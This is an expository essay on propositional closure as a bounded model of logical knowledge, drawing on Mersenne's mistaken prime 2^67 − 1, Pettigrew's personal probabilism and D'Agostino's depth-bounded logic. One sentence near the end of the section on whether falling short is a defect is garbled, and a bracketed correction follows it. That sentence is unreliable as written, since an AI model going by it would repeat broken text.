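# Propositional closure as a model of bounded logical knowledge

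## Logical omniscience and what a bounded model must do

Propositional closure is a model, used in epistemology and logic, of what a reasoner with limited powers of deduction knows. The model starts with the sentences the reasoner explicitly accepts, called its base, and adds every sentence that follows from them by the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". It leaves out sentences that follow only by reasoning about "all" or "some". In the usual models of knowledge, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Propositional closure is one modest way to avoid this property.

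An old mistake in arithmetic shows why anyone would want to. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed the exponents n, up to 257, for which he took 2^n − 1 to be prime, that is, to have no divisors except 1 and itself. The list included 67. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, a history of such searches, thinks it obvious that Mersenne did not check every number he listed, and finds his certainty all the more curious for that. He was wrong about 67. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors:

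2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone who can do long multiplication can check this in a few minutes. Finding it was another matter. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes sifting the first sixteen million natural numbers for a factor and getting nothing, before he found a way to write the number as a difference of two squares. (The well-known story that the job took him "three years of Sundays" rests on a single, not very reliable source, as Corry points out.)

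Cole was not the first to contradict Mersenne. He reports that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced, based on his own calculations, that neither 2^67 − 1 nor 2^89 − 1 was prime. The reference site PrimePages' *193707721* credits Lucas with demonstrating this for 2^67 − 1 in 1876. Corry is more doubtful, since Lucas's statements about the number were unclear and sometimes contradictory. Lucas was also wrong about 2^89 − 1, which was found to be prime in 1911. Cole's factors settled the question for 2^67 − 1 beyond dispute, 259 years after Mersenne's list.

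Mersenne accepted the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and Cole's equation follows from them. If his beliefs included all their consequences, then in 1644 he already believed that 193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1. But he also believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. His beliefs would then contradict each other, and since every sentence follows from a contradiction in standard logic, he would have believed everything. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, observes that real people with conflicting beliefs avoid believing everything only because they do not draw all the consequences.

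The most popular formal models have the same problem for a different reason. In these models, an agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every possible situation the agent has not ruled out. Logical truths hold in all possible situations, so the agent believes all of them. If the agent believes one sentence and also believes that it implies another, both beliefs hold in every remaining situation, so the second sentence does too, and the agent believes it. 2^67 − 1 is not prime in any possible situation, so on this account Mersenne could not have believed that it was, yet he published the claim. One proposed repair limits knowledge to sentences the agent is aware of. Parikh objects that mathematicians are aware of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but still do not know whether it is true.

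Switching from belief to degrees of belief does not help by itself. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) explains the problem for probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the axioms of probability. The first axiom gives every logical truth probability 1, and the axioms together imply that a person must be at least as confident of a consequence as of whatever entails it. So nobody could ever have been rationally less sure of Fermat's Last Theorem than of the axioms of arithmetic, even before there was a proof. Most people will find that hard to accept, especially since the first proof Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error.

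### Two logics, and what an algorithm can settle

Propositional logic is the logic of the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It treats whole sentences as units, each either true or false, and works out the truth or falsity of compounds from them. Parikh gives a small example of an agent who really is logically omniscient. It uses three sentences: "Pandas live in Washington DC", "Quine was born in Ohio" and "Rabbits are called gavagai at Harvard". There are eight possible combinations of true and false. Jill believes the first sentence, and believes that the other two are either both true or both false, which leaves her two combinations: all three true, or only the first. To decide whether to believe a compound, she evaluates it in both. "If Quine was born in Ohio, then rabbits are called gavagai at Harvard" is true in both, so she believes it. "Quine was born in Ohio" is true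 in one and false in the other, so she suspends judgment. As Parikh notes, she still has to calculate these answers.

First-order logic adds the quantifiers "for every" and "for some", and represents the objects and properties that sentences mention. An example that Dogramaci takes from the philosopher David Christensen shows what this makes possible. Kelly believes that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near a grizzly cub in the wild. First-order logic lets her apply the general statement to herself (if Kelly is near a cub, Kelly is in danger) and then conclude that she is in danger. Propositional logic has no rule for the first of those steps, because it treats the general statement, "Kelly is near a cub" and "Kelly is in danger" as three separate units with no logical connection between them.

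Mathematicians usually begin from axioms, sentences they accept without proof. The Peano axioms, which Giuseppe Peano published in 1889, are a standard set for arithmetic, and one common version includes "for every x, x + 0 = x". A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. These rules can be very simple. For example, modus ponens, one of the most common, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that a small set of such rules is complete for first-order logic, meaning that every consequence of a set of axioms has a proof.

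Dogramaci points out that requiring a rational person to draw every conclusion one simple step away leads to full omniscience for first-order logic. The requirement applies again after each step, and because first-order logic is complete, simple steps can eventually reach every consequence. Many people who reject logical omniscience still accept this requirement. A bounded model has to restrict the number of steps, the sentences that may appear in a proof, or, as propositional closure does, the kinds of step the agent can take.

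The quantifiers are a good place to draw the line because validity is decidable in propositional logic but not in first-order logic. A type of question is decidable if some algorithm answers every question of that type correctly in a finite time, however long. A propositional sentence is valid if it is true under every assignment of true and false to its basic parts, and an algorithm can check every assignment. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides first-order validity. A machine can list all possible proofs and will eventually reach one for any valid sentence. If the sentence is not valid, the search may run forever, and the machine has no general way to tell whether continuing will produce a proof.

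But decidability is a weak guarantee, because a decision procedure can take too long to use. Mersenne's question was decidable, since he could have divided 2^67 − 1 by 2, 3, 4 and so on until he reached the factor 193,707,721. At one division a minute, day and night, that would have taken about 368 years. Propositional reasoning can also take impractically long. Parikh objects to explaining ignorance by computational difficulty at all, because such difficulty is a property of infinite families of questions. Any single truth has a very short proof in a sound system that has it as an axiom. Parikh is right about this, so a theorem about algorithms can't explain Mersenne's ignorance about one number. The objection is less damaging to a general model of an agent, which has to cover how the agent would handle a whole range of questions.

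### Whether falling short is a defect

Isaac Levi, a philosopher in the American pragmatist tradition, did not agree that logical omniscience misdescribes people. He kept full closure but reinterpreted it. According to Tamminga (2003), *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, he did so because his set of an agent's beliefs includes those the agent is logically committed to as well as those the agent is aware of having. Olsson (2006), *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, compares such a commitment to a promise and illustrates it with a map. A woman who believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg learns that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is now committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, whether or not she has thought of it. When she does think of it, her commitments stay the same and she only gets better at fulfilling them. People can fail to fulfill their commitments for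 reasons such as limited calculating capacity, emotional turmoil or distraction.

On this view, Mersenne was committed in 1644 to believing that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and he failed to fulfill that commitment. The logician Haim Gaifman, who rejects the view, reports that Levi calls such failures a malady and their remedy therapy.

In *The logic of full belief* (1997), Levi takes it as fairly uncontroversial that logic supplies standards for how we ought to think, but he rejects Gottlob Frege's explanation that logic is a body of truths and we ought to believe what is true. That reasoning would also oblige us to believe all the true laws of physics, and Levi agrees with Frank Ramsey that taking on such a duty is "jousting at windmills". One might say the same of a duty to believe every theorem of arithmetic. The best reply available to Levi's side is probably Christensen's, which returns to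 the grizzly example. Kelly reasons badly because she believes both premises and misses the conclusion. Her acquaintance Cherry believes the general statement but doesn't know where Kelly is, so she doesn't reason badly by failing to conclude that Kelly is in danger. Logic therefore makes demands on us that mere facts do not. Christensen thinks that removing every mistake like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience.

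Dogramaci does not think the example generalizes that far. Kelly has every reason to care whether she is in danger, and the conclusion follows in one short step. Most consequences are neither interesting nor easy to reach. He borrows Gilbert Harman's principle that one should not clutter one's mind with pointless inferences, such as from "birds fly" to "birds fly or the moon is cheese". On his proposal, a person must believe a consequence only if she is interested in it, or ought to be, and it is either simple or one she recognizes as a consequence. Mersenne was certainly interested, but he had no way of seeing that the answer followed. By Dogramaci's standard he did nothing wrong in failing to deduce it, although he can still be blamed for sounding so sure.

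Gaifman goes further in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), where he treats limited deduction as part of what thinking is. Deduction takes time and effort that could go to any other way of finding things out. Someone who spends an hour factoring a number can't spend it at a telescope or on a different number. Mersenne's list also wrongly left out the exponent 61, and he could not have used a rule of logic to decide whether to check 61 or 67.

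This seems to me-free bookkeeping the decisive consideration for anyone building a model.

 

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "For anyone building a model, this is the decisive consideration."]

Levi's account keeps full closure as an ideal and, as Olsson describes it, does not explain how an agent gets from its actual state to the ideal one. Olsson adds that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to carry it out. It is hard to see how Mersenne's commitments could have made him more likely to work out whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. A model of what he could be expected to know has to consider which deductions he could feasibly make.

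### Four tests for a bounded model

The agent must be able to carry out the reasoning that the model ascribes to it. That reasoning must at least be decidable, but the 368 years of division suggest that decidability is not enough.

The model must also allow for ignorance. It should be able to represent someone who accepts ordinary arithmetic but thinks 2^67 − 1 is prime, without implying that he believes everything or that his belief is impossible.

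The agent should also know the obvious consequences of its axioms. Someone who accepts that x + 0 = x for every x but cannot conclude that 0 + 0 = 0 has hardly understood the axiom, and Kelly should be able to work out that she is in danger. This requirement is in tension with the demand for ignorance, because Cole's factorization is also a consequence of simple axioms, though a more distant one.

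Finally, the model must represent probabilities, because Mersenne's real fault was overconfidence, which a model with only belief and disbelief cannot express. To do so, it must keep some logic. Parikh imagines Carol, who gives probability 0.3 to one event, 0.3 to another, and 0.8 to the claim that at least one of them happens. An opponent can stake $3 on each event and $2 against the claim, at Carol's odds, and will collect at least $10 for his $8 whatever happens. Carol needs only the logic of "or" to see what is wrong with her numbers. If a model drops even that, its probabilities constrain nothing. Dogramaci makes this complaint against a rival proposal that replaces logically possible worlds with whatever the person thinks possible.

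## What propositional closure is

Propositional logic breaks a sentence into parts at its connectives. A part with no outermost connective can't be broken down further and is a prime sentence. Some prime sentences are atomic, meaning they apply a property or relation to named things, like "Kelly is in danger" or "0 + 0 = 0". The others begin with a quantifier, like "for every x, x + 0 = x". A quantified sentence can contain any number of connectives, but they are all inside the quantifier's scope, so propositional logic can't split the sentence at them.

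Finding the prime parts of a sentence is mechanical. Split the sentence at its outermost connective, do the same to each piece, and continue until every piece is prime. Brackets ensure that there is only one way to do this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, work through an example, with an arrow for "if … then":

((1 + 1 = 2) and (for every x, x > 0)) → (for some y, for every z, ((7 > 1 + 1) → (y + z > 2)))

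The outermost connective is the first arrow. Its left side joins "1 + 1 = 2" and "for every x, x > 0" with "and". Its right side begins with a quantifier, so it stays whole. The sentence therefore has three prime sentences as parts. "7 > 1 + 1" would be prime on its own, but here it does not count as a part because it is inside a quantified sentence.

As a refinement, Garrabrant and colleagues read "for every x" as shorthand for "it is not the case that for some x, not". This makes "everything is F" the negation of "something is not F" by definition, so an agent limited to propositional logic can see that the two conflict. If both quantifiers are basic, the two are unrelated prime sentences and the agent can accept both. But even with the shorthand, the agent can't tell that "everything is non-F" means the same as "nothing is F". The first becomes "it is not the case that for some x, not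 not F", and the double negation makes its quantified part a different prime sentence from "something is F". What the agent knows therefore depends slightly on notation, which is awkward for a model of knowledge. Taking both quantifiers as basic is simpler and treats "everything is F" as a single prime sentence.

### From truth assignments to the closure

A truth assignment makes each prime sentence either true or false, in any combination. The truth or falsity of every other sentence then follows:

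- "not S" is true when S is false;
- "S and T" is true when both parts are true;
- "S or T" is true when at least one part is;
- "if S then T" is false only when S is true and T is false.

A sentence is a tautological consequence of a base if it is true under every assignment that makes the whole base true. A tautology is a sentence that is true under every assignment whatsoever, so it is a tautological consequence of any base, even an empty one. The propositional closure of a base Γ is the set of all its tautological consequences:

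Cl(Γ) = {S : every assignment that makes all of Γ true also makes S true}

For example, suppose an agent accepts "either A or everything is F" and also accepts "not A". There are two prime sentences, "A" and "everything is F", and so four assignments:

| A | everything is F | either A or everything is F | not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
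| false | false | false | true |

The agent's two sentences are both true only when A is false and "everything is F" is true. So "everything is F" is in the closure, and the agent knows it.

It can know this without knowing what "everything is F" means. If that sentence is replaced throughout with "nothing is F", "some Gs are H" or a sentence in a language the agent can't read, the table stays the same. The agent only has to recognize the same string of words when it recurs. *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay by David Chapman on his site Meaningness, calls propositions "opaque" to propositional logic because it has no access to their internal structure. So an agent that has concluded that everything is F can't then conclude that some named object b is F.

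Propositional closure also misses some very simple logical truths. "If b is F, then b is F" is a tautology, so the agent knows it whatever is in the agent's base. "For every x, if x is F, then x is F" is just as certain to anyone who understands it, but it begins with a quantifier, so propositional logic treats it as a single prime sentence, which some assignments make false.

When the base is finite, a fixed procedure settles whether a given sentence belongs to the closure:

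1. List every prime sentence that occurs in the base or in the given sentence.
2. Write a row for each way of making them true or false. For n prime sentences there are 2^n rows.
3. Cross out every row that makes some member of the base false.
4. Look at the remaining rows. If the given sentence is true in all of them, it is in the closure. If it is false in even one, it is not.

The procedure can ignore all other prime sentences in the language because the truth of a sentence depends only on its own prime parts. It always finishes, so membership in the closure of a finite base is decidable, although each new prime sentence doubles the size of the table. An infinite base is harder because no table can contain all of it.

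A base can also contradict itself. If it includes both "A" and "not A", step 3 crosses out every row. No row is left in which any sentence is false, so every sentence is in the closure. An agent whose beliefs conflict at the level of the connectives is therefore modeled as believing every sentence. This doesn't happen when the conflict can be found only by reasoning about "all" and "some".

### Worlds that first-order logic rules out

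Parikh's Jill believed whatever held in every combination of true and false that she had not excluded. Propositional closure applies the same idea to worlds, where a world is a row of the truth table extended to cover every prime sentence in the language. The agent knows a sentence exactly when it is true in every world where the agent's base is true. This restates the earlier definition.

In this model, as in the usual possible-worlds models, an agent knows what is true in every world it has not ruled out. The usual models include only worlds where all the laws of logic hold, but this one requires only the laws for the connectives to hold. No world makes "A and B" true and "B" false, but some worlds make "everything is F" true and "b is F" false. Others make "for every x, x + 0 = x" true and "0 + 0 = 0" false. These worlds are impossible under first-order logic, but the agent can't rule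 them out. Because it has more worlds to consider, fewer sentences are true in all of them, so it knows less.

One of these worlds makes every sentence beginning with "for every" true. Each Peano axiom either begins that way or is a conditional whose consequent does, so all the axioms are true in this world. So is Mersenne's claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime, if it is written as "for every x and every y, if x times y is 2^67 − 1, then x is 1 or y is 1". The base of an agent with these beliefs is false in every arithmetical structure but true in this world. The model can therefore describe someone who accepts ordinary arithmetic and wrongly believes that 2^67 − 1 is prime, without implying that he believes everything.

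### Probabilities and Boolean omniscience

An agent's degrees of belief can be represented by giving each row of the table a non-negative number, with the numbers adding up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the numbers in the rows where it is true. In the four-row table above, the numbers might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from top to bottom. "Everything is F" then has probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and "either A or everything is F" has probability 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent becomes certain of the second sentence and of "not A", only the row with 0.3 remains. The agent rescales that number to 1, and the probability of "everything is F" rises from 0.4 to 1.

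The ordinary laws of probability follow from this addition. The probability of "not S" is 1 minus the probability of S. The probability of "S or T" is the probability of S plus that of T, minus that of "S and T". Carol's numbers, 0.3 for each of two events and 0.8 for at least one of them, are still impossible, because no assignment of probabilities to the rows produces them. Every tautology has probability 1, since it is true in every row. "For every x, if x is F, then x is F" is a prime sentence, so it can have any probability from 0 to 1.

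This blocks the argument that the laws of probability require logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate that argument with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In the propositional version, the equation and the claim about the digit are separate prime sentences. A row can make the equation true and the claim false, and that row can have positive probability. A consequence must still be at least as probable as whatever implies it, but only when the implication is a tautology.

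The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists everyday evidence against logical omniscience, such as a person who says she is more confident that the 12th digit of π is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. He warns that such remarks don't settle the matter by themselves, since "credence" is a theoretical term. A truth table can represent her confidence using ten prime sentences, one for each possible digit, and a base which says that exactly one of them is true. Ten of the 1,024 rows satisfy the base. If she gives each of those rows probability 0.1, "greater than 3" has probability 0.6, because six digits qualify, and "smaller than 3" has probability 0.3.

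*Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this property of an agent Boolean omniscience. Such an agent is certain of every propositional tautology and gives probability 0 to every propositional contradiction, but it need not be certain of any other logical truth. The post argues that Bayesian reasoning requires only Boolean omniscience. For example, someone who bets on the color of the next ball from an urn must be certain that it will be white or not white, but the bet doesn't depend on whether she is certain of Fermat's Last Theorem.

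A more ambitious reasoner might need a more expressive language, so the post imagines one whose atomic sentences describe points in space and time, such as that a certain point is blue or that there is an elephant between two other points. The reasoner assigns a probability to every combination of truth values for these sentences. Because these probabilities add up to 1, tautologies automatically get probability 1, and the reasoner never has to check whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

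A commenter pointed out that the language of points and elephants can't express Fermat's Last Theorem, so the agent gives the theorem no probability at all, rather than a probability below 1. The post's author agreed. Adding quantified sentences to the language as prime sentences fixes the example. Fermat's Last Theorem then has its own column in the table, and the agent can give it probability 0.7 without breaking any rule that governs the connectives.

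Another objection in the comments concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. One such program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and prints the observed data only if it finds one. Judging this program as an explanation requires knowing whether it ever prints anything, which amounts to knowing whether the theorem is true. The author was persuaded at first and called this the most convincing counterexample so far, but then doubted that knowing what a program does is the same as giving a theorem probability 1. In any case, Solomonoff induction is one demanding method of setting probabilities, and its assumption that the agent knows what every program will print doesn't show that the laws of probability require such knowledge.

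Chapman's criticism of the view that probability theory extends all of logic supports the post's main point. He argues that probability theory extends propositional logic but not first-order logic, because by itself it can't express relations among several objects. He traces the contrary belief mainly to E. T. Jaynes's book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. Some people also cite Cox's 1946 theorem as proof that probability theory covers all of logic, but Chapman replies that the theorem concerns only propositional logic. He sees the restriction to propositional logic as a limitation, but it is useful for modeling ignorance of mathematics. The axiom that logical truths have probability 1 doesn't specify which logic, and propositional logic is enough for the probabilities to add up correctly.

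### More than a list, less than first-order closure

The simplest way to avoid logical omniscience would be to credit an agent with its base and nothing else. Such an agent could accept "A" and "B" and not "A and B", and nothing in the model would count that as an oversight. First-order closure goes to the other extreme and adds everything that is provable from the base. For the agent that accepts "either A or everything is F" and "not A", the three models give these results, where b is a named object:

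| Does the agent know this? | Base only | Propositional closure | First-order closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | yes | yes | yes |
| A or not A | no | yes | yes |
| everything is F | no | yes | yes |
| b is F | no | no | yes |
| for every x, if x is F, then x is F | no | no | yes |

Many philosophers say that an agent believes the base explicitly and its consequences implicitly. Girle (1998), in *Delusions of Omniscience*, finds this acceptable but asks where the line between the two falls and whether it is ad hoc. Propositional closure at least sets a definite limit on what it adds, since it includes only the consequences that follow from the base in virtue of the connectives alone.

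Girle also distinguishes knowing every logical truth from knowing every consequence of what one knows. He describes a logic called N whose agent has only the first ability: it knows every tautology but may fail to combine two things it knows. An agent with propositional closure has both abilities within propositional logic. An agent that knows every tautology and applies modus ponens will reach every tautological consequence of its base, because "T" follows from "R" and "S" exactly when "if R and S, then T" is a tautology.

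The logician E. J. Lemmon proposed a similar agent in 1959. His "rational man" knows every theorem of propositional logic and every consequence of what he knows, but he need not know that he knows any of it. Lemmon saw that such a man would know even a tautology with 396 different variables, whose truth table has 2^396 rows, and he accepted this as part of the idealization. Girle objected that Lemmon's agent, though more reasonable than the stronger alternatives, was still too good at deduction to model human or machine belief.

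## Decidable does not mean affordable

An agent with propositional closure can in principle settle any question about what follows from a finite base, but the table it needs doubles in length with every new prime sentence. For a computer that checks a billion rows a second, the cost grows like this:

| Prime sentences | Rows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
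| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 6 × 10^73 years |

A truth table for 300 prime sentences has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimate of about 10^80. Most adults have more than 300 opinions, and propositional closure models them as holding every tautological consequence of those opinions taken together.

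A cleverer method might avoid drawing the whole table, but we have good reason to think that no method is fast in every case. Computer scientists usually count a method as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One row that makes a sentence false is a short proof that it is not a tautology, just as Cole's two factors were a short proof that 2^67 − 1 is not prime. Nobody knows of equally short proofs for every tautology. The class coNP consists of the questions whose "no" answers all have short, quickly checkable proofs.

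The tautology question is coNP-complete, which follows from Stephen Cook's 1971 work. It belongs to coNP, and every other question in coNP can be translated into a question about tautologies in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for tautologies would therefore give one for the whole class and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For this reason, D'Agostino (2015), in *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, considers a feasible decision procedure for propositional logic highly improbable.

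Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but one important method of reasoning, resolution, is known to need very long proofs in some cases whether or not they do. Resolution looks for contradictions using a single rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Suppose someone believes that eleven pigeons are sitting in ten holes, each in some hole and no two in the same one. Expressing this belief takes 110 prime sentences, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 5", and 561 statements built from them, which cannot all be true. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of such a contradiction grows exponentially with the number of holes. A child who can count sees the contradiction at once. Stronger propositional systems can imitate counting, and Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that they have proofs of polynomial length. The difficulty Haken found therefore comes from resolution,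 and the pigeonhole question itself is not especially hard.

In practice, computers often do much better than checking every row of the truth table. SAT solvers are programs that search for a row in which a given set of sentences is all true, and engineers use them on problems with many thousands of prime sentences. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are colored red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same color. With one prime sentence per number, the truth table for this problem would have 2^7825 rows. The computation took about two days on 800 processors and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

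The number of rows in a truth table is a poor guide to how hard a particular question is. Solvers succeed on many large cases, but propositional closure requires the ability to settle all of them. Most current solvers in effect search for resolution proofs, so Haken's theorem applies to them, and a pigeonhole problem with a few dozen pigeons can be too hard for a solver that has no special technique for counting. A solver with a time limit would be a more realistic model of a reasoner, but which propositions counted as known would depend on the details of the program.

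### The student and Peirce's law

Even a very small table takes some work. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is asked about Peirce's law:

((p → q) → p) → p

She understands the arrow and can read the formula. Pettigrew thinks she is surely not irrational if she is less than certain of it when she starts her table, or if she becomes more certain with each "true" in the final column. Suppose she starts with confidence 0.6 that it is a tautology, and gives 0.1 to each of four ways it could fail, one for each row. Every row she finishes eliminates one of these, and she rescales the rest:

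| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | Peirce's law | Her confidence after this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | 0.67 |
| true | false | false | true | true | 0.75 |
| false | true | true | false | true | 0.86 |
| false | false | true | false | true | 1 |

An agent with Boolean omniscience would be certain whether a formula is a tautology before drawing the first row of its truth table. The model therefore can't represent a person's doubts about a formula with just two sentence letters, although it can represent her doubts about Fermat's Last Theorem.

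The reason to think she must be certain comes from two main arguments that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. According to the Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, degrees of belief are irrational if they commit a person to bets that together lose money in every possible world. According to the accuracy argument, due to James Joyce, they are irrational if some alternative is closer to the truth in every possible world. In 1967 Ian Hacking noticed that the Dutch book argument depends on which worlds count as possible, and Pettigrew extends the point to the accuracy argument.

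Pettigrew follows Hacking and counts the worlds that are personally possible, meaning those that the person has not yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. He does so because rationality, on his rough account, is doing the best one can from one's own limited perspective. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to turn down any bet that would in fact have won, which is absurd. Counting every world that could really have existed is still too demanding. Someone who has never learned that the activist Stokely Carmichael was Kwame Ture can't rule out a world in which Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not, although no such world could exist.

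This changes the verdict on Carol, who gave probability 0.3 to each of two events and 0.8 to the claim that at least one of them happens. Suppose she hasn't noticed that the claim is just "one or the other". She then can't rule out a world in which neither event happens and the claim is true. In that world her opponent loses all three of his bets, so his profit is not guaranteed from her point of view. The accuracy argument fails in the same place. The following table measures error by squaring the distance between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding up the results. It compares Carol's numbers with an alternative of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.73:

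| World | Carol's error | Error of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| both events happen, claim true | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| exactly one happens, claim true | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| neither happens, claim false | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| neither happens, claim true | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The alternative is better in every logically possible world but worse in the impossible one that Carol has not ruled out. Once she sees how the claim is built, she rules that world out, and both arguments apply to her again.

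Pettigrew's general rule, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's degrees of belief to come from assigning probabilities to her personally possible worlds, which are like the rows of a truth table. With three sentences, A, B and a third, there are eight worlds if she has ruled nothing out, and any degrees of belief are allowed. If she learns that the third sentence is "A or B", four worlds remain. Her probability for "A or B" must then be at least as high as her probability for A and for B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, it must equal the sum. Boolean omniscience is the special case in which she has ruled out every world that breaks the rules for the connectives, and no others.

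Dogramaci objected that such a rule is empty, since any proposition might be false for all someone knows. Pettigrew replies that there may be no sentence everybody has to be certain of, but it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. He has proved "if p implies q, then not q implies not p" many times, so he has ruled out the worlds where it is false and would be irrational to doubt it. Another worry is that a sentence might be true in every world a person hasn't ruled out without her noticing. Pettigrew answers that this can't happen, because ruling out all the worlds where a sentence is false includes realizing that one has ruled them out.

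That answer has a difficulty, because the student already understands the arrow and knows how the formula is built. Carol only had to notice that her third claim was an "or" sentence to rule out the worlds that break the rule for "or". If understanding a connective is always enough to rule out the worlds that break its rule, the student has already ruled out every world where Peirce's law is false, and she should have been certain of it from the start. Pettigrew therefore has to distinguish understanding the arrow from applying it to this formula, and say that only applying it rules out worlds. This is plausible, but it depends mostly on the notion of ruling out, which he deliberately leaves open.

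A more practical objection is that the account excuses laziness, because a person who never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew, like Hacking, answers with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information. A person facing a decision can compare what she expects to gain by learning more first with the effort it would take. Suppose an exam question about Peirce's law is worth ten points. With confidence 0.6, the student expects six points if she answers right away and ten if she draws the truth table first. She should draw it if the four extra points are worth more to her than the effort. By the same reasoning, she need not draw a table with 2^100 rows. This also explains why we expect more from a logic teacher, who can check a familiar law with almost no effort, and why an agent who can reason without any effort should be logically omniscient.

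### Limiting the nesting of cases

Pettigrew tells us how a person should respond to ruling out a world, but not which worlds she is able to rule out. D'Agostino starts instead with the inferences. In his model a sentence can be true, false or undetermined, depending on the information the agent actually has. The ordinary truth tables still apply when the parts of a sentence are known, but they may not settle its value when both parts are undetermined. In an example he takes from W. V. O. Quine, someone who can't tell whether an animal is a mouse or a chipmunk will still deny that it is both, but may have no view on whether it is a mouse and in the kitchen.

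At depth 0, the agent uses only information it already has. From "A or B" and "not A" it can infer B, and from "if A then C" and A it can infer C, but it can't suppose something for the sake of argument. Now let A be "the cub is in the tent", B "the cub is in the canoe" and C "Kelly is in danger", and suppose Kelly accepts three sentences:

- A or B
- if A then C
- if B then C

At depth 0 she can't reach C. She doesn't know A or B individually, so no rule gets her started. In D’Agostino's tables, all three premises can be true while A, B and C are undetermined. At depth 1 she may split into cases once:

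1. Suppose A is true. Then C follows from "if A then C".
2. Suppose A is false. Then B follows from "A or B", and C follows from "if B then C".

Both cases end in C, so she knows C. The depth of a proof is the largest number of suppositions in force at once, so depth 2 allows a further split inside a case. With no limit on depth, the agent can make every valid propositional inference.

Limiting the depth makes the reasoning feasible. If the premises and conclusion contain n symbols in total, a procedure can decide what follows at depth 0 in time proportional to n². At a fixed depth k, with suppositions restricted to parts of the premises and conclusion, the time is at most proportional to n^(k+2). For 1,000 symbols, this means on the order of a million steps at depth 0, a billion at depth 1 and a trillion at depth 2. The number of steps grows quickly with depth, but at these depths it is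 still far smaller than 2^300.

The model also tolerates contradictory beliefs better than propositional closure does. An agent at depth 0 believes everything only if its base is contradictory at depth 0, which it can check quickly. Deeper contradictions don't have this effect. For example, it takes a case split to show that three pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only two holes. Since proofs of a fixed depth can be turned into resolution proofs of polynomial length, Haken's theorem implies that an agent of any fixed depth will miss this kind of contradiction once there are enough pigeons. Parikh objected that computational difficulty belongs only to infinite families of questions. D'Agostino thinks his approach avoids this objection because depth is a property of a single proof.

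But the lowest level is very weak. D'Agostino points out that depth 0 has no tautologies, not even "A or not A". His tables also don't allow the agent to infer "B or A" from "A or B" when both parts are undetermined, and anyone who hesitates over that inference has hardly understood "or". Depth 1 fixes both problems by allowing one case split, but that is also enough to prove Peirce's law. If p is true, the whole formula is true because its consequent is p. If p is false, "p → q" is true, so "(p → q) → p" is false, and the whole formula is true again. Depth measures how complicated a proof is, which is little guide to whether anyone has found it yet. So neither level fits the student, who understands "or" but is still unsure of Peirce's law.

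### Why short proofs don't add up

A simpler way to limit an agent would be to allow only proofs of, say, ten steps or fewer. Gaifman argued against this in his 2004 paper. Suppose B can be proved from A in eight steps, and C from B in another eight, but the shortest proof of C from A takes sixteen. Then provability in at most ten steps is not transitive, because the agent can get from A to B and from B to C but not from A to C.

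Transitivity matters for probability because logicians usually assign probabilities to classes of equivalent sentences, so that "A and B" and "B and A" count as the same proposition. In propositional logic these classes form a Boolean algebra, a structure in which "and", "or" and "not" obey their usual laws. Without transitivity there are no such classes, because a sentence B might be equivalent to both A and C while A and C are not equivalent to each other.

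Assigning probabilities directly to sentences doesn't avoid the problem. If B must be at least as probable as A whenever there is a ten-step proof of B from A, then short proofs can be chained together, just as Dogramaci's simple steps were. A theorem must then be at least as probable as the axioms behind it, however long its proof, so the limit on steps has no effect. Without this requirement, the agent could be more confident of A than of something it can easily derive from A.

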